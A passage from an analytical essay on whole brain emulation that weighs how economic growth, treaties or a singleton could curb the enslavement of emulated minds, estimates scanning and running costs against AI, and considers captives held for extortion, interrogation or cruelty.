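How quickly this could happen depends mainly on how fast economies grow. Suppose two countries start out equal and strict rules reduce one country's growth rate by a tenth.

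| Doubling time in the lax country | Time until its economy is ten times larger |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.8 years |
| 18 months | 50 years |
| 16 years | 530 years |

The strict country would have centuries to adjust at today's speed, but at Hanson's most extreme speed it would lose its position before most legislatures could finish a major reform.

Some of the rules in the first table would slow growth much more than others. Once wages are near the cost of running an emulation, owners usually gain nothing extra from coercion, so a ban on slavery should have little effect on growth. A right to change hosts might even speed up growth by making hosts compete. Large endowments, limits on copying and secure computing that doubles the running cost would slow growth much more. A strict country under pressure could drop some of these last three rules and keep the ban on slavery and the right to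 leave.

Countries that protect emulations from coercion could also attract people. People would presumably avoid being scanned in a country whose courts treated the scan as property, and emulations with rare skills might move to wherever they were safest, much as medieval serfs left their lords for towns. But a country that allows piracy doesn't need to attract specialists, because it can make many copies of each one from a single stolen snapshot.

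Strict countries could refuse to buy services from firms that don't let inspectors in. If these countries made up most of the world market, their boycott would remove much of the profit from slavery. The boycott would work better for services that emulations provide in person than for code or accounts, which a front company could resell.

### What a treaty or a singleton would have to do

A treaty against slavery would have to cover nearly every country with a lot of computing power. Its members would also have to accept refugees and refuse to send them back, whereas Bohemia required runaway serfs to be returned.

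The members would also have to track chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) discusses moving AI chips into monitored sites and using satellites and power records to look for others. It points out that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city.

Koopmanschap and Barten think states could monitor new chips because so few companies can make them. Only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. As breaking a treaty takes less computing, they expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. In an economy full of emulations, chip-making might spread to many more countries, which would make new chips harder to track too.

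Moving chips into monitored sites would also put most emulations in buildings that governments control. To keep a government from abusing this, the treaty could require hosts to let residents leave for another country and let foreign inspectors check that they did. Such a treaty might prevent a state from enslaving millions of people, but national police would still have to deal with someone who kept three captives in a basement.

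A singleton could ban slavery without worrying that another country would undercut it. Shulman thinks joint inspection teams could grow into a singleton, which could also prevent other harms of competition. Competing emulations might have to adopt alterations that raised their output but risked insanity or a change of values, because those who refused would go out of business. Competing space colonists might spend almost everything on spreading faster and leave little for lives worth living. He thinks a singleton would have to form before people dispersed through space, after which coordination might be impossible.

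But under a singleton, escaped captives would have no other country to run to, and inspectors who found abuse would have no outside power to alert. The singleton would therefore need independent bodies within it that could expose its crimes and block its orders. If each body could veto enforcement, one that profited from slavery could protect it, but if a majority could overrule the others, it could enslave a minority.

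Several countries that inspect each other and accept each other's refugees therefore seem safer than a singleton, even though some captives would remain hidden. This advantage depends on whether growth is slow enough for treaties to keep up. If economies doubled every month, a country could grow about a thousandfold during ten months of talks.

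## If artificial intelligence does the work first

Owning or stealing an emulation is profitable mainly because of the work it can do, and that work is worth little if ordinary software can do it for less. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that other kinds of artificial intelligence are less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, so employers in his scenario want emulations for a substantial period.

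Hanson presented the scenario again in February 2026 at a conference in Puerto Rico, where the host, the Foresight Institute (2026), described his talk as a thought experiment. Ten years after his book, he said in Info-Tech Research Group's interview *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)* that emulation was "not obviously the first kind of AI" people would get. He still sees a substantial chance that emulation will be the first to reach human level, but he now fears, and perhaps expects, that it will take longer than he had hoped. He added that if a hundred books about the future are worth having, one of them can be about a future with a 1 per cent chance of happening.

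Hanson based his assumption on what AI researchers told him about their own fields. In a 2017 talk, he said they had reported coming 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability in twenty years, without speeding up. At that rate, getting all the way would take two to four centuries, the figure in his post *Researcher returns diminish*. At today's pace, the economy would double about twenty times in three centuries. If emulations arrived when AI was halfway there, AI would need ten more doublings, which would take ten months in an emulation economy that doubled every month. So even on Hanson's assumptions, emulations might not be the best workers for long in calendar time, though ten months would feel like more than 800 years to emulations running at a thousand times human speed.

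The estimate of two to four centuries now looks far too long. Language models write software and draft contracts, while nobody has emulated a mouse's brain. "Less than halfway" was a much safer assumption in 2016 than it is today, though it is hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure how far AI has come.

Hanson has another argument that doesn't depend on the rate of progress. In *Why Age of Em will happen*, he says machines may overtake humans quickly because computers keep improving and brains don't. Emulations would run on computers too, so ordinary software wouldn't have this advantage over them. It would have to outcompete them by being better software, and whether it did would depend on how much computing a copied brain needs.

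### From a fly's brain to a human's

Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of several adult fruit fly brains, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They have also imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish and were still correcting the maps in 2025. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, and the cubic millimetre of human brain mentioned earlier is about a millionth of the whole brain.

Models based on the fly maps reproduce some known patterns of activity. In one of them, switching on the neurons that taste sugar activates a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. But most of these models keep the strength of every connection fixed, so the simulated fly can't learn to avoid a food that made it ill. They also leave out most of the chemicals that change how neurons respond when an animal is hungry or sleepy. The most advanced simulation of a whole worm moves like a worm, but it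 can't learn either, and it doesn't copy any particular worm.

Some simulations are much larger. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of a whole mouse cortex at rest, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Another team simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, at about 1/120th of natural speed. Since nobody has mapped a whole mammal's brain, neither model could be a copy of an individual.

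The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 for recent zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 by 2030. The table shows the $100 and $1 figures multiplied by the number of neurons.

| Brain | Neurons | Cost at $100 per neuron | Cost at $1 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | $14 million | $140,000 |
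| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion | $70 million |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion | $86 billion |

These figures are rough, partly because mammals have larger and more complicated neurons. Asimov Press reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and having people correct the software's mistakes would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. In the human sample, experts spent over three and a half hours correcting each neuron. At that pace, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, so the cost depends mostly on whether AI can take over the corrections.

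More money for scanning wouldn't supply all the missing measurements. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) calls a complete understanding of what each neuron is doing at any given time "currently impossible". Nobody has recorded every spike from even 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The scan also destroys the brain, so it shows each connection at only one moment. To learn the rules by which connections change over hours or days, researchers would have to follow the same connections in a living brain, which they can't yet do in enough detail. An emulation without those rules might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but it couldn't form lasting memories.

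Zanichelli and colleagues think faithful emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons may be possible within a decade, for a few hundred million dollars. Human emulation is probably much further off. In his 2014 model, Sandberg estimated a 2.4 per cent chance of it arriving before 2040 and a 50 per cent chance before 2064, assuming it ever arrives. He made that estimate before the recent progress in AI.

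### What a copied brain would cost to run

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work. Its author expects AI to match humans within twenty years, and probably within five to ten. Even if AI reached that level tomorrow, the author thinks it would need at least about a year to produce a human emulation, because neurons grown for experiments take months to mature and a careful team would want to test the method on mice before destroying a person's brain.

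The post estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly for their memory. With 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, it would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior office worker. The author thinks the same chips could run the emulation at up to roughly five times human speed, which would lower the price to $8,000 per hour of work.

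AI is a harder competitor for emulations than human workers are. A leading model writes a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation would take several hours and cost about a million times as much. The 20,000 chips needed to run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once. All the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations.

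Hardware gets cheaper, and if its price halved every two years, an emulation running at human speed would cost as little as the office worker after about 15 years. For emulations to become the main workers, AI would have to remain unable to do the job, or at least unable to do it for less, throughout those years. Until then, employers could give biological humans any work that AI couldn't do.

The post also answers Hanson's point about hardware. It cites an estimate that matching a brain's abilities takes about 10^15 operations a second, whereas emulating a brain takes roughly 3 × 10^17 to 10^18, or 300 to 1,000 times as much computing. Evolution had to build brains out of cells, and much of what brains do is irrelevant to office work. Engineers might train a smaller network to imitate an emulation, but the author doubts that it would stay faithful to the person over months or years.

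The author says they wrote the post with Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's AI models. They say that all the ideas are their own and that they edited the main text extensively, but that Claude wrote most of the appendices. The estimate of how many chips an emulation needs comes from an appendix, so it deserves some caution. But only a very large error would change the near-term conclusion, because even with a hundred times fewer chips, an emulation would cost $400 an hour, twice as much as the office worker. The claim that emulations will never compete is less certain, because it depends on AI continuing to improve after emulation becomes cheap.

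Governments could also stop AI from improving. The post describes a worldwide moratorium on AI development as the best case for emulation research, but puts the chance of both a moratorium and useful emulations at only about 1 per cent. If a moratorium lasted until emulations cost less than human workers, employers would have the same reasons to copy, own and steal emulations as in Hanson's scenario.

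### Could emulation research speed up AI?

Hanson's assumption may be even less likely to hold if partial emulations give AI researchers useful methods, as opponents of emulation research fear. A company that discovered how the cortex learns from a few examples could use the same method in its AI before anyone understood hormones or sleep.

Researchers would also be tempted to use machine learning wherever they didn't know how the brain works, because finding a method that performs well is easier than finding the one human neurons use. The result might behave like the original person for thirty seconds and then gradually turn into something more capable and less human. On this argument, an unfinished emulation project could produce dangerous AI without ever producing an emulation.

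The LessWrong post gives a much smaller estimate, that spending $100 million on emulation before human-level AI arrives would bring that AI forward by about a day on average, because neuroscience contributes little to progress in AI. That average could include a small chance of an important discovery, so it doesn't refute the opponents. But it suggests that AI will probably arrive first mainly because so many people are working on it directly.

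### Forced labour when labour is cheap

The reasoning below about how AI would affect the earlier mechanisms is inference, and doesn't come from Hanson or the LessWrong post. Suppose AI can do a year of an emulation's work for a price p. No employer would then pay an emulation more than p for that year. With the earlier running cost of 10 and another 5 for coercion, the most anyone could gain is as follows.

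| Price of AI doing a year's work | Free emulation's earnings after running costs | Owner's gain if q = 0.5 | Owner's gain if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 35 | 85 |
| 20 | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| 1 | −9 | −14.5 | −14 |

In the bottom row, even a perfectly obedient slave loses its owner 14 a year. The first emulations would be in an even worse position if the post's estimates are right. If an emulation costs 200 times as much to run as a human does to hire, a running cost of 10 corresponds to a human wage of only 0.05.

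Lenders wouldn't finance a copy that could never pay its rent, so the huge population of workers at subsistence wages wouldn't appear. Most of the emulations that did exist would be made for other reasons. A dying person might pay for a scan, for example, or a laboratory might want a subject to study.

Emulations would need money that didn't come from working, such as the broad mix of assets that Hanson recommends in the Info-Tech Research Group interview. But few people could afford to keep running at first. Running an emulation at $40,000 an hour costs about $350 million a year. With the earlier interest rate and falling hardware prices, it would need a fund of nearly $900 million to keep running at human speed. Slowing down might save much less than Hanson assumes, because the emulation needs most of its chips to hold its data, however slowly it thinks. Slowing down would save more if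 the data could be kept in cheaper storage between steps.

An emulation can't bargain by refusing to work if nobody needs its work. In Hanson's scenario, even a captive has some power because its owner wants careful work. If AI does the work instead, the owner could switch the captive off and rent the chips to an AI company. An ordinary emulation without savings would face less risk of a lifetime of forced work, but more risk that nobody would pay to keep it running.

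Some forced labour could still be profitable. If customers want a new song from a particular singer, or a company wants its late founder's opinion, a copy of that person may be worth far more than an AI that does similar work. But someone who stole the copy would have to sell its work without revealing where it came from, and a good imitation might satisfy most buyers.

The political dangers depend less on wages. Irene's copies could win an election without doing any useful work, if she could afford to run them for a day. Someone planning a coup might prefer obedient AI to the loyal copies Shulman describes, so a shortage of emulations wouldn't do much to prevent a coup.

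### Captives who don't have to work

Other reasons for holding an emulation captive don't depend on its labour. The table estimates the cost of acting on four of them at $40,000 an hour, and again 40 years later if hardware prices halved every two years. The times are illustrative.

| What the captor wants | Running time | Cost at first | Cost 40 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat to use for extortion | 1 hour | $40,000 | 4 cents |
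| A secret | 4 hours | $160,000 | 15 cents |
| Results from 1,000 short experiments | 1,000 hours | $40 million | $38 |
| A victim | 1 year | $350 million | $330 |

Interrogation could be worthwhile even at the first price. An AI may be better than any human at guessing passwords, but it doesn't have a particular minister's memories of a private meeting. A foreign government might consider $160,000 a low price for questioning a copy of the minister, who would remember what was said.

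Emulated minds would probably be used first for experiments, because developers would need experiments to make emulation work. The LessWrong post warns that an early upload might be "effectively drunk or insane", since small chemical differences in a brain can change how someone thinks. The developers would presumably adjust the model and restart it. If the failed versions were conscious, some might spend their whole lives confused or in pain. The post also notes that training a smaller network to imitate a person could mean running an emulation of that person through years of experience to collect data. The original might have signed a consent form, but the copies would face the same problem as Nadia's copy, and they might be in no state to object.

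Extortionists would threaten to hurt a copy unless the original or the family paid. AI makes it easy to fake a video of someone begging for help, so they might not bother with a real captive. But if families learned to ignore the videos, a captor who had a real copy would want to prove it, perhaps by having the copy answer a question about a childhood holiday. Paying wouldn't guarantee the copy's release, because the captor could keep a snapshot and demand more money later.

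Some people who want to be cruel might settle for an AI character that only acts hurt. Others would want to hurt a real person, or a particular one, such as a former wife or a political enemy. Neither low wages nor cheap AI labour would deter them.

This would move the greatest danger to captives from the early years to later ones. Owners who want labour have the most to gain early on, when few people who want a victim could afford one. Later, almost anyone could afford one, and the computer might be small enough to hide in a house.

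A thief who stole a snapshot early and waited for cheaper hardware would have to pay for storage. The LessWrong post estimates that an emulation's connections and their current state take up 3 to 5 petabytes, which would cost $60,000 to $100,000 a month to store at the cloud prices it quotes. That is too much for most criminals but very little for a government, and storage will probably get cheaper. The first people scanned might therefore be safe from private captors for decades, and then be in danger from a snapshot stolen in the first year.
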